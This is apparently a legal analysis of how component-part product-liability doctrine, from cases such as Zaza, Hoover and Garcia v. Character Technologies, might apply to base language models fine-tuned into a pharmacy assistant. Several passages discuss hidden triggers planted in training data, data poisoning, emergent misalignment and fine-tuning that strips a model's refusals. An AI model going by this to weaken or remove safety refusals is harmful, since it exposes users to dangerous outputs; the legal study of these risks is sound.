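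The justices split four to three on whether International should have put a warning on the tank. The majority thought it pointless to warn of a danger that the owner, the engineers, the installer and the trainers already knew about. The dissenters replied that International knew what would flow through the tank, that the tank would work without the safety devices, and that a label would have cost little. The dissent seems stronger on this point. Maxwell House's knowledge could not protect Zaza unless the company passed it on or acted on it, and the company had chosen to leave the devices out.

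### Raw materials with many uses

A supplier of general-purpose material is even less likely to be held liable than a fabricator like International. *In re TMJ Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), decided by the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with about 280 lawsuits over artificial jaw joints. Vitek had made the implants partly from Du Pont's Teflon film, which was meant to protect the material underneath from wear. The film broke into particles, and patients complained of pain and damage to the surrounding bone. Each implant sold for at least $50 and contained a few cents' worth of Teflon. Vitek had gone bankrupt, so the patients had to seek compensation from its suppliers.

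Du Pont knew about the medical use. In 1967 it wrote to the hospital where Vitek's founder, Charles Homsy, was doing research that it did not make Teflon for medical purposes. It mentioned published reports that pure Teflon implants wore badly and tended to disintegrate in load-bearing joints. Du Pont supplied the material only after the hospital signed a disclaimer and Homsy replied that later research had solved the problem. American regulators authorised the implants in 1983 and ordered them off the market in 1991.

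The court ruled for Du Pont on both design and warnings. The film was safe in many products, from pipe insulation to solar collectors, and the mistake was Vitek's decision to put it in a jaw. The patients argued that Du Pont could foresee this use, but the majority considered that irrelevant because a duty based on foreseeability would force suppliers to second-guess every customer. It noted that the result might be different for a supplier that had designed its part specially for one use or had some control over the final design.

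One judge dissented, reasoning that a jury could find Du Pont knew Teflon would break up in a load-bearing implant however Vitek designed it. Holding Du Pont responsible for what it already knew would not oblige any supplier to research its customers' products. The majority's argument about cost is not really an answer to this. Du Pont's warnings are a better answer, at least as far as Vitek is concerned, but they went to Vitek and the hospital and did not reach the patients.

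The decision is also weaker evidence of each state's law than its size suggests. The parties had agreed that component law was the same everywhere, so the court did not examine the law of each state where patients had sued.

California has a more precise version of the raw-material rule, which its courts developed in a case about silicone breast implants. A supplier owes no duty to users of the finished product if all four of these conditions hold:

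1. The material is not inherently dangerous.
2. The supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer.
3. Manufacturing changes the material substantially.
4. The supplier has only a limited role in creating the finished product.

The silicone supplier won even though it knew what the buyer was making.

### When the material itself causes the harm

The doctrine does not protect a supplier whose own material injures someone during its intended use. In the California Supreme Court's *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc* (2016), a worker who had spent more than 30 years making metal parts, mostly at one foundry, developed scarring of the lungs and blamed fumes and dust from the defendants' materials. Some defendants supplied metal for the furnaces, while others supplied plaster, sand, limestone and marble for the moulds.

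The trial court dismissed the claims because the suppliers had sold only raw materials, but the California Supreme Court disagreed. Section 5 concerns harm from a finished product, and Ramos's complaint was about harm from the materials themselves. The complaint also alleged that the suppliers knew and intended that the foundry would melt the metal and make moulds from the other materials, so the suppliers had no need to investigate an unfamiliar product.

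The claimants in *Ramos* still had to prove that the materials were defectively designed or had inadequate warnings, and that this caused the disease. The suppliers could still argue that they had been entitled to leave the warnings to the employer.

The California Supreme Court had set out the rule for that argument a month earlier, in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, a very large manufacturer of asbestos products. Traces of it ended up in cement pipe. William Webb, a warehouse worker and driver, handled the dusty pipe between 1969 and 1979 without any warning and later developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. The jury put 49% of the fault on Johns-Manville, 18% on Special Electric and 33% on others. The trial judge set aside the verdict against Special Electric because Johns-Manville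 already knew so much about asbestos.

The California Supreme Court found that the judge should have let the verdict stand. A supplier of hazardous material has a duty to warn the people who will eventually encounter it, but it can meet that duty through an informed intermediary, meaning a buyer that knows about the danger. California lawyers usually say "sophisticated intermediary". The supplier must prove two things:

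- It gave the buyer adequate warnings, or it knew that the buyer was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
- It actually relied on the buyer to warn the users, and it was reasonable to do so.

Whether reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could have warned users directly. A manufacturer of ski bindings met this test in an earlier California case. It knew that its bindings didn't work properly with certain untreated boots. It had no practical way of reaching each skier, but it told the rental shop how to recognise and treat these boots, and the court held that this was enough.

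Special Electric had a much weaker case. Johns-Manville understood asbestos in general, but nobody had shown that it knew how much worse crocidolite was. At least one salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other kinds. Nor was there evidence that Special Electric had actually relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A supplier therefore can't avoid liability merely by pointing out afterwards that its customer was large and expert.

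Two justices would have required a supplier to warn the buyer or know that the buyer was actually aware of the danger, since a warning in the sales contract or on the packaging costs almost nothing. They also doubted that raw-material suppliers still have no way of reaching users, because information technology has improved so much. Their doubt seems right, and it could make the rule more demanding over time without any change in its wording.

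The informed-intermediary rule protects suppliers less than the raw-material rule does. Du Pont had no duty to warn the patients, so the quality of its warnings to Vitek did not decide the case. Special Electric did have a duty to warn people like Webb, and it had to prove that it had carried out that duty in an acceptable way. The duties differed because the court regarded Teflon film as safe in itself, while crocidolite is inherently dangerous.

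### Parts that someone adds later

In other cases the harm comes from something a later owner adds to the supplier's product. Patrick O'Neil served on the aircraft carrier USS *Oriskany* from 1965 to 1967 and supervised sailors who repaired equipment in the engine and boiler rooms. The repairs released asbestos dust, and O'Neil developed mesothelioma nearly 40 years later. Crane had supplied valves for the ship and Warren had supplied pumps, at least 20 years before O'Neil came aboard. The valves and pumps originally contained asbestos seals, but the Navy had long since replaced those seals with ones from other companies and had wrapped the equipment in other companies' asbestos insulation.

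In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously for manufacturers whose equipment the Navy had used with other companies' asbestos products. The court held that manufacturers could be liable only if their own products had contributed substantially to the harm, or if they had participated substantially in creating a harmful combination. It was not enough that they could foresee the use of asbestos with their equipment, because they had no control over what the Navy bought and earned nothing from the asbestos products. The court suggested that a broader duty to warn would require match makers to warn about dynamite. It worried that people would ignore warnings if every manufacturer had to warn about every product that might be used with its own.

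Two earlier California cases show what the exceptions cover. In one, a worker became ill from the dust produced by grinding metal with power tools. The dust came from the metal and from other companies' abrasive discs, but the complaint alleged that the tools had no function without the discs and that the discs were harmless until the tools powered them. In the other, a manufacturer designed a bin for a particular spot in a factory, close to the factory's exposed rotating shaft. The designer visited the site but never noticed the shaft, which later caught a cleaner's arm. A jury could decide that the manufacturer shared responsibility for placing the bin so close to the shaft.

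The court did not decide what should happen when a product *needs* a dangerous part to work. The Navy's specifications called for asbestos, but no evidence showed that the pumps and valves needed it.

The United States Supreme Court took up that question in *Air and Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Two Navy veterans had developed cancer after working around pumps, turbines and blowers. The manufacturers had delivered much of this equipment without asbestos, and the Navy added it later. By six votes to three, the court held that a manufacturer has a duty to warn about a later part if three conditions are met:

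- Its product requires the part.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use.
- It has no reason to believe that users will realise this.

A product "requires" a part if the manufacturer tells the buyer to add it, if the original part will need replacing with a similar one, or if the product is useless without it. The majority rejected a broader rule based on foreseeability alone. It reasoned that the manufacturer of the main product is often better placed than the maker of the part to understand the danger of the combination. Manufacturers already have to warn about their own products, so an extra warning should be a small burden. The dissenters thought the warning should come from the company that makes the dangerous part.

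*DeVries* applies only to maritime law, the federal law that governs injuries at sea, which has traditionally protected sailors. The majority expressly declined to set a rule for other cases, so a state court applying its own law can still follow *O'Neil*. But New Jersey courts ruled differently in *Whelan*. An appeal court held in 2018 that manufacturers had a duty to warn about asbestos replacement parts their products needed to keep working, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2020.

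### How much depends on the state

Courts widely accept the basic idea. In 2001, the Tennessee Supreme Court found that every court to consider the doctrine had accepted it, and adopted section 5 as an accurate statement of Tennessee law. According to a Fifth Circuit opinion about a generator engine, the Texas Supreme Court has also adopted the section. However, *The Buck Stops Here*, an article in the *Florida Bar Journal*, treated adoption in Florida as an open question.

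States that accept the doctrine may word it differently. According to Porter Wright's *Ohio Court of Appeals reaffirms component parts doctrine*, a component maker in Ohio can lose its protection if the part is "defective or dangerous", or if the maker builds the finished product or substantially participates in designing it. "Dangerous" could cover more than "defective", since a well-made knife is dangerous without being defective. The New Jersey court decided *Zaza* under the state's own products liability statute, and cited only a draft of the new Restatement in support.

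A state can also accept section 5 but define a defect differently from the Restatement. California treats section 5 as an accurate statement of its rule on components, but it lets a claimant prove a design defect by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Restatement's drafters rejected that test. The same component could therefore be defective in itself in California but not in a state that follows the Restatement on both components and design defects.

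### What a court would ask the supplier

The wording varies, but a court deciding whether a supplier of any part or material is liable would probably need answers to these questions:

1. Did the finished product cause the injury, or did the supplier's own material cause it during its intended use?
2. Was the part defective when it left the supplier, under that state's tests for manufacture, design and warnings?
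3. Does the part have many safe uses, or did the supplier design it for this one?
4. If the supplier worked to the buyer's specifications, were they obviously dangerous?
5. What else did the supplier do to help design the finished product, beyond giving technical advice about its own part?
6. Did combining the part with the rest of the product create the defect, and did that defect cause this injury?
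7. If someone added the harmful element later, did the supplier's product need it in order to work?
8. What did the supplier know about the danger at the time, and what did it tell the buyer?
9. Did it have good reason to trust the buyer to warn the users, and could it have warned them itself?

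## Is a base model a component in the eyes of the law?

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit against Google go forward on the theory that Google had supplied a component of another company's chatbot. The parties settled before anyone had to prove the facts, so the case shows how such a claim can go forward, but not whether it can succeed.

### The claim against Google

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app in which people chat with AI versions of fictional characters. He became strongly attached to one of them and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker Character Technologies, the company's two founders, and Google.

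The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a language model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. According to Garcia, they wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused because of its safety and fairness policies, and they left that November to start their own company. Google began supplying the startup with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024 the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the startup's model and rehired both founders.

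In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume Garcia's factual allegations were true and decide only whether they would support a valid claim. It applied section 5 of the Restatement, which it took from a 2002 Florida appeal court decision.

Garcia first had to allege that Google had supplied a component. The court reasoned that Google would have supplied nothing if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. It compared this to an earlier case in which brand-name drug companies did not become component suppliers when makers of generic drugs copied the label of a brand-name drug. But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google" and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and the court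 considered these allegations enough.

The court relied on the cloud partnership in assessing Google's participation in the design. Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. The court contrasted this with a case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, but the collaboration did not count as substantial participation. Garcia also alleged that the model's human-like manner made the app defective and led her son to read too much into its words.

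The reasoning about participation is the weakest part of the ruling. A supplier, such as an electricity company, can be indispensable to a product without having any say in its design. Under the explanation of section 5 that Tennessee adopted, Google would have had to do something more specific to count as participating, such as shaping its technology for this app or helping Character Technologies adapt the app to that technology.

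The court also left unclear what the component was, referring at different points to Google's models, its architecture and its chips. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, told Law360 that Google could be liable for "supplying the digital infrastructure" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, 2025). A Google spokesperson replied that the company had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

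A separate claim against Google for aiding and abetting also survived. This claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and the court accepted that Google might have had that knowledge because its employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman objects that Google had no chance at this stage to show what anyone had done about those concerns after 2021. He thinks such evidence could change the result later.

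The case never reached that later stage. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) reports that the court refused in July 2025 to clear the way for an immediate appeal. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit. The companies also agreed to settle similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas.

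### How far the ruling reaches

Some commentators read the order very broadly. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* suggests that the whole AI supply chain could end up in court. Goldman, who disclaims expertise in product liability, worries that any company that lets others build on its model could be strictly liable for whatever they build.

That fear seems exaggerated. A claimant under section 5 still has to prove either that the component was defective or that the supplier substantially participated in the design. Garcia did not have to prove anything. The order is also one trial court's view of Florida law, which other courts can decline to follow.

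Developers that publish their weights could cite the passage about public technology and argue that they, too, have only made technology public. But the court was discussing a company that had perhaps built something similar for itself, whereas a fine-tuner that downloads weights puts the developer's actual file into its product. A court would probably find it easier to call that file a component than anything Garcia described.

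### Can a model be a product?

Section 5 applies to components of products, so the patient in the pharmacy case must first persuade a court that product liability covers software like this. The Restatement defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. It also counts other things, such as electricity, as products when people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way.

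Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. When parents or victims blamed violent video games for killings, courts held that the games' content was not a product. Courts have disagreed about apps. A California trial court said Facebook was more like a service, while a federal court in the same state looked at individual functions of social media platforms and found some comparable to physical goods. In Florida, a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the driver's app was distracting, and a trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned its design, not any idea it expressed.

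The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took the same approach to Character.AI. It held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its defects, such as the lack of age checks, and not from ideas or expressions within it. Goldman calls this distinction illusory, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

The line is particularly hard to draw for a base model. The company that runs an app chooses the app's age checks, reporting buttons and content settings. A file of weights does little except produce text. A complaint that the pharmacy failed to have a pharmacist review the answers is about how someone built the service. If the patient complains that A's model produced the words "five tablets", A can reply that this is a claim about words. The patient would do better to complain about a general tendency that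 A could have changed in training, such as giving a number of tablets without asking for their strength.

How A released the model also matters, because product liability covers only sales and other commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a free release of weights may qualify if the developer gave them away for commercial advantage, for instance to increase demand for something else it sells. A release without such a motive almost certainly would not qualify. So if A is a university laboratory, the patient may have no product claim against it, even if a company that published the same file would face one.

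If the definition were broadened to cover every free release, a hobbyist who put the same model into a free app could also become liable, because everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects. Ramakrishnan thinks this would be a bad result and doubts that courts could avoid it without making a series of exceptions.

When A keeps the weights on its own servers, the model looks more like a service because nobody else receives the file. But Character.AI also ran on remote servers, and the Florida court still found that it could be a product.

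AI companies continue to dispute in court that product liability applies to chatbots. In a May 2026 motion to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, Google argued that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In October 2026, Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported that OpenAI had told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be a product, in response to three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University.

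McWaters and Stubblefield see a shift towards claimants, and note that a California court has grouped a set of cases under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". That title does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, and the defendants in those cases made the chatbots themselves. Even a clear ruling that ChatGPT is a product would leave open whether a model inside someone else's chatbot is a component. Some legislators have proposed bills that would declare AI systems to be products.

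### When is a general-purpose model defective?

Suppose a court accepts that A's model is a product. The patient must then show that it was defective when it left A.

A planted trigger is the clearest candidate for a defect in a component. *The Foundry Problem*, a March 2026 Stanford Law School blog post, argues that a model with a hidden trigger has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its intended design. This argument would help claimants because liability for manufacturing defects is strict. The post adds that a manufacturer is liable for a defective part it builds into its product, even if the defect originated with someone else, and treats poisoned training data the same way.

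Ordinary bad behaviour fits the category of manufacturing defects less well. If A's training ran as planned and the model still confuses tablets with milligrams, this copy has not departed from its intended design. Ramakrishnan doubts that even very serious behavioural flaws in models are manufacturing defects.

It is also unclear whether a wrong answer is a design defect. Ramakrishnan points out that developers use an automated search to find weights that work, rather than designing them in the usual sense. Developers plainly do design some parts of a system, such as a chatbot's standing instructions to please its users. But if the instructions were fine and the developer failed to test for a dangerous tendency, asking a jury about "an alternative design" is a roundabout way of asking how much testing was reasonable.

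The wording of the question can still help the patient. Under California's standard jury instruction on weighing risks against benefits, the claimant must prove that the product's design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. For a general-purpose model, the result depends largely on which benefits the jury counts. A will point to everything the model does well, from translation to programming, while the patient will want the jury to consider only the model's answers about medicines.

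The alternative also has to be feasible. If the patient argues that A's refusals were too easy to remove, they have little evidence so far that hardening a base model works. If they argue that the model gets doses wrong, they could look for a competing model of similar size and date that gets doses right.

A failure to warn may be easier to prove than a defective design. Developers know that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and they could easily warn customers about it. A would answer that B, a company that fine-tunes models for a living, already knew this. That defence is stronger if the missing warning concerns fine-tuning in general than if A had found a specific problem with doses and did not disclose it.

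### Participation under each supply route

If the base model is sound, A's liability under section 5 depends on its part in the integration, and so differs greatly between the three supply routes.

**Downloaded weights.** A hardly participates by publishing a file and some documentation, and may never learn that B exists. Even answering B's technical questions about the model would not be enough, because the Restatement's drafters excluded ordinary technical advice.

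If B fine-tunes the model on A's servers, the reasoning in *Garcia* would help the patient, because B's model could not exist without those servers. Taken literally, however, that reasoning would make every provider of hosted fine-tuning a participant in every customer's product. The court suggested a limit when it discussed aiding and abetting. Routine services that anyone can buy do not count as substantial assistance, but the plaintiff alleged that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies. A standard service that lets B upload a file and pick a few settings looks routine. If A's engineers choose the settings or rewrite the examples for B, the service is no longer routine.

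In hosted fine-tuning, A could also be seen as the manufacturer of the derivative model, working to B's specifications, because A's computers change the weights, store the result and produce every answer the patient reads. A would then be in a similar position to International Sheet Metal, which built the coffee company's tank from someone else's plans. The New Jersey court protected the firm unless the plans were obviously dangerous. By that standard, A should refuse a file full of harmful answers, but it need not notice that accurate pharmacy conversations count in tablets.

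**Joint engineering.** A is most exposed to liability when its scientists work in B's team or help decide which data to mix in during pre-training. This resembles the drafters' examples of substantial participation, but the car-seat case suggests that collaboration alone may not be enough. A court would want to know whether A's staff helped decide how the assistant should handle doses or only kept the training runs from crashing. The evidence will be in project records and messages, which the patient can get only through the lawsuit.

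### Applying the rule to the pharmacy

When A's base model already gives the five-tablet answer, the component rule fits fairly well, because the part had a fault that survived fine-tuning and caused the injury. A would probably argue, as Du Pont did about Teflon, that the model is useful for many things, that A said it was not for medical use, and that the mistake was putting it in a pharmacy. That argument would be stronger if the error is rare in general use and appears only with unusual prescriptions, and weaker if A advertised the model's medical knowledge. B's failure to test the answer would add B as a defendant but would not by itself remove A.

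When B's training removes a refusal that A's model had, A can say that its part was sound when delivered. Similarly, nobody could fairly call Komatsu's press in the Memphis factory defective just because another company's layout forced the factory to switch off the press's light curtain. The comparison is imperfect, because switching off a light curtain is a visible choice, while a fine-tuner can remove a refusal without noticing. The patient could therefore argue that A should have warned of this risk. If the refusal was hiding a confusion already in A's weights, the patient could also argue that the part was defective when A delivered it.

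The first half of section 5 does not help the patient when the error comes only from combining A's model with B's data. A's model answers correctly on its own, so the claim depends entirely on A's participation. A would very likely avoid liability if B downloaded the weights, and probably would if B used a standard hosted service. If A's scientists worked on the assistant with B, a jury could find A liable even though its model was sound. This result is sensible because in the last case A helped design the assistant and could have tested the combination.

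### Where the comparison breaks down

Fine-tuning changes the base model itself, whereas a valve bolted into a ship remains the same valve. After full fine-tuning, every weight may be different, and nobody can extract A's contribution from the finished model to inspect it.

Liability should not depend on whether B trains a low-rank adapter and keeps it as a separate file or adds it to A's weights, because the model gives the same answers either way. The difference can look bigger than it is because a separate adapter leaves A's weights unchanged inside the product, where they look just like a component. Adding the adapter to the weights overwrites A's original numbers.

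California's raw-material rule may be a better match in one respect, because it covers materials that the buyer will transform. But it protects suppliers that sell in bulk to sophisticated buyers, and anyone can download A's weights. The rule also requires that manufacturing substantially change the material. Fine-tuning costs little, and it may leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged or make the model broadly misaligned. A court would have to decide whether to measure the change by its cost, by the difference in weights or by the difference in behaviour.

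A base model that has had safety training is also much closer to a finished product than silicone or steel is. The pharmacy could have put A's model in its chat window without any fine-tuning. This weakens the usual excuse that a component maker knows little about the final use. As Stanford Law School's post argues, a developer training a model on a large scrape of the web in 2024 would know that people would use it for medical, legal and financial questions. Courts in the older cases held that foreseeing a use is not enough for liability, but they were protecting suppliers from having to study unfamiliar industries. That burden is smaller for A, which can test its own model on warfarin questions in an afternoon.

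Models suit the doctrine better than machinery does in one respect, because an exact copy of a downloaded base model can be kept indefinitely. An expert can therefore test the component as the supplier released it, whereas courts in asbestos cases had to reconstruct what a pump had contained decades earlier.

### Other ways to sort out who is responsible

Scholars who accept that component law fits base models imperfectly disagree about what to do instead. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (Botero Arcila, 2025) keeps the law on components and raw materials as a source of principles for assigning liability. The relevant factors include each party's relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the deployment context, whether the supplier should foresee specific uses and risks, and how much each party participated in the harmful outcome.

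In the pharmacy case, efficiency is probably the most useful of these factors. When the error appears only after fine-tuning, testing the finished assistant is the most efficient way to catch it, which favours making B responsible. When the error was in the base model, one correction by A would protect the customers of every fine-tuner. Expertise is less decisive, since A knows more about training and B should know more about pharmacies. Considering foreseeability would change the law in some places, since the majority in the Teflon case thought it irrelevant.

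A list of factors with no fixed weights leaves a lot to the judge, and the patient still has to get the evidence. A report by Botero Arcila, which Mozilla commissioned and summarised in 2025, addresses these problems more directly. It proposes that companies along the chain share responsibility if the claimant can show fault, with better access to evidence and a lighter or reversed burden of proof. In some cases it would apply strict liability.

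Stanford Law School's post draws a sharper distinction between structural and instructional defects. Structural defects arise in pre-training and include learned biases, memorised private data, and triggers planted in the training data. The post holds the base developer responsible for these, arguing that nobody downstream can repair them. Instructional defects come from fine-tuning, prompts or deployment, and the post holds the fine-tuner or deployer responsible for them.

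The post also proposes a safe harbour for base developers. A developer that followed a published set of data controls, including checks on where its data came from and tests for planted triggers, would be presumed not to have been negligent about structural defects. A claimant could defeat the presumption by showing that the developer knew of a specific risk and failed to apply the control meant for it. Before licensing a model, the developer would also have to record which biases and privacy risks it had tested for and what it had fixed, in a document like the safety sheet that comes with a chemical. This record would be useful to B under any liability rule. The presumption covers only negligence, so it would not by itself defeat a strict liability claim over a manufacturing defect.

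The distinction works for a fault that clearly comes from pre-training. It runs into trouble elsewhere:

- A fine-tuner can repair some faults that start in the base model, including some planted triggers.
- The post defines the base model as the result of pre-training alone. If A made a mistake in its own safety training, the fault would be instructional, and A would have to count as a fine-tuner of its own model.
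- Emergent misalignment involves both kinds of cause, since the fine-tuner's bad examples activate patterns that were already in the base model.
- The error that arises only from A's model combined with B's accurate data belongs in neither category.

Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence law and have courts develop it. Negligence applies whether or not a model is a product and whether or not the developer released it for profit. It also covers failures that are hard to describe as defects. For instance, if A's staff ignore signs that a customer is fine-tuning a hosted model for a malicious purpose, the problem is A's supervision, not the model's design.

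Because negligence is difficult to prove, Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioural malfunction" doctrine. A jury could infer negligence from a model's behaviour alone when that behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or when it clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. Telling a patient to take five times the prescribed dose of warfarin would seem to qualify. The patient could then reach a jury without first paying experts to reconstruct how the companies trained the model.

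When two companies are involved, however, the malfunction does not show which of them was careless. It is reasonable to infer carelessness by B, which released the assistant that gave the answer, but much less reasonable to infer it by A if the base model answers the same question correctly. Applying the doctrine fairly to both would require some evidence about the base model's behaviour.

The patient would also have to show that the carelessness caused the injury. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whose argument Ramakrishnan discusses, thinks this will often be too hard, because the claimant must show that the tests a developer skipped would have prevented the harm. Weil favours strict liability for that reason. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the requirement to prove causation when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. Many courts presume, for example, that people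 would have heeded a warning they never received.

The pharmacy case suggests that both are partly right. If B never asked its assistant a dosing question, causation is easy to show, because the first few questions would have exposed the error. If A skipped some tests of a base model that gives the correct answer, the patient should not win on that ground, however lenient the court is, because those tests would have found nothing. The hard case is a rare fault in the base model that more testing might have caught.

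*Garcia* also illustrates a problem with any approach that makes developers more liable for risks they know about. Google's internal research on LaMDA helped Garcia's claim survive. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find, and concludes that courts can't replace regulation that applies before harm occurs. A base developer that never tests for dosing errors has no damaging test results to hand over, although a claimant could argue that failing to test was itself negligent.

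*Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, is more doubtful that claimants will easily hold either the developer or the deployer responsible under American law. Many statutes and torts require proof of what the defendant knew or intended, and proof of any kind is hard to gather. The chapter still identifies possible routes to compensation but expects long court battles over them.

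The chapter also warns that the constitutional protection of free speech may shield a model's output, or even the model itself. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that this protection barred every claim. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. Goldman considers that position plainly wrong. If a higher court agreed with him and extended the protection to dosing advice, the patient could lose against both A and B, regardless of how the law treats components.

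## Does a fine-tuner who weakens a safeguard take over the liability?

If A's model refused to give doses and B's training removed that refusal, A will argue that B made a safe product dangerous. Makers of industrial machinery have long used the same argument when a worker is hurt after someone removes a guard. The argument often defeats a claim of defective design, but a claim that the maker should have warned people can survive.

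### Machines without their guards

The leading New York case is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, from 1980. An employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and the machine later caught a worker's hand. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, dismissed the worker's claims against the manufacturer in both strict liability and negligence, because the gate would have prevented the accident if the employer had left it alone. It did so even though the manufacturer knew what the employer was doing to the gate. According to Judge Abdus-Salaam's opinion in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), under *Robinson* a manufacturer is not responsible for changes that destroy the usefulness of a key safety feature, "however foreseeable" they were.

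A manufacturer can still be liable for failing to warn when someone else's alteration of its product defeats a design claim, the New York Court of Appeals held in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998). Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old who had recently immigrated to the United States, caught his hand in a meat grinder a week into his job. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard, but someone removed it while Liriano's employer owned the machine. The grinder had no warning to use it only with the guard attached.

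The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, then upheld the jury's verdict against Hobart in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation*. Hobart had argued that everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous, but the court answered that a warning can also tell people about a safer alternative. A sign saying that a road is steep adds little if drivers can see the hill, but a sign pointing to a flatter road is useful. Similarly, a new worker may know that a grinder can crush a hand but not that it comes with a guard.

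The jury assigned 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to the employer, and at a partial retrial jurors put a third of the fault on Liriano himself. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* describes a later case of this kind in which both the design claim and the warning claim failed.

Ohio gives more weight to what the manufacturer could foresee. In *Welch Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. O & K Trojan, Inc* (1995), Judge Bettman dealt with an added part rather than a missing guard. Someone who was never identified had connected a 12-volt wiring harness to the 24-volt power supply of a front-end loader. The harness short-circuited and started a fire that destroyed the loader and a maintenance shed.

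The trial court ruled for the manufacturer, Trojan, without a trial, but the appeal court reversed. Trojan's engineer had admitted that the company could have anticipated someone fitting a 12-volt radio. Ohio's product liability statute counts foreseeable modifications among the risks of a design, so the owner could go to trial on whether a feasible change, such as a fuse or circuit breaker, would have prevented the fire. If A's staff predicted in an email that customers would fine-tune away the refusals, the email could therefore help the patient's design claim in Ohio, while in New York A could argue that it was irrelevant.

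### Guards that wear out

The employer in *Robinson* bypassed a working guard on purpose. Many fine-tuners weaken a model's refusals only as a side effect of training on harmless data, so *Hoover* is a closer match for them.

A farmer owned a tractor-driven machine for digging post holes. A plastic shield covered part of the rotating shaft, including a protruding nut and bolt. The shield sometimes hit the ground during digging, and after about four years it was too broken to stay on, so the farmer threw it away. A replacement cost $40 and took at most half an hour to fit, but he thought it would only break again. A family friend borrowed the machine, and the shaft caught the friend's 16-year-old stepdaughter by the jacket and tore off her arm.

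The jury awarded about $8.8 million. It put 67% of the fault on the companies that made, distributed and sold the digger, 30% on the farmer and 3% on the stepfather. The companies relied on *Robinson*, but the Court of Appeals upheld the verdict. Abdus-Salaam reasoned that the farmer had not bypassed a working guard, because ordinary use had arguably already destroyed it. *Robinson* protects the maker of a safe product, and a jury could find that a product with such a fragile guard was never safe. It therefore mattered whether the maker could foresee the rough use that broke the guard, even though foreseeability would still not have mattered if someone had removed a working one.

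The distinction between bypassing a guard and wearing it out applies well to fine-tuning. A company that trains a model specifically to stop refusing is like the employer who cut the gate. A company that trains a model on insurance forms and accidentally removes its refusals is more like the farmer, except that the farmer could see that the shield was gone, while the company may not notice the change unless it tests the model.

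*Hoover* also suggests what a claimant would look for in A's records. The shield had hit the ground during the manufacturer's own field trials, yet nobody tested how much ground contact it could withstand. The equivalent for A would be to release a model for fine-tuning without first fine-tuning it on ordinary data and checking whether it still refused harmful requests.

That wouldn't be enough to win a design claim. The court did not accept that a guard must last as long as the machine, and A's refusals presumably don't have to survive every kind of training either. In *Hoover*, the claimant's engineer proposed a steel shield, or a guard without which the machine would not run. The patient would need a comparable design for a language model, and published attempts to harden base models have not yet produced one.

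### Is the loss foreseeable, and does publishing weights invite it?

After the experiments published since 2023, a base developer can hardly deny that it could foresee that ordinary fine-tuning would remove some refusals. But some public derivatives turned out safer than their originals, and nobody could have told from the base model alone which refusals a particular customer's data would remove. This general knowledge is enough to support a duty to warn customers and tell them to test, but it is much weaker support for the claim that A should have foreseen this assistant's mistake about warfarin.

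B had access to the same publications, so foreseeability is a poor way to choose between the two companies. It can justify holding either or both of them responsible.

New York has an exception that might apply to developers who publish their weights. A manufacturer loses the alteration defence if it purposely made the product to "permit or encourage" use without the safety feature, as the New York Appellate Division put it in *Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc*. Anyone with the weights can change them, so a claimant could argue that A permits use without refusals.

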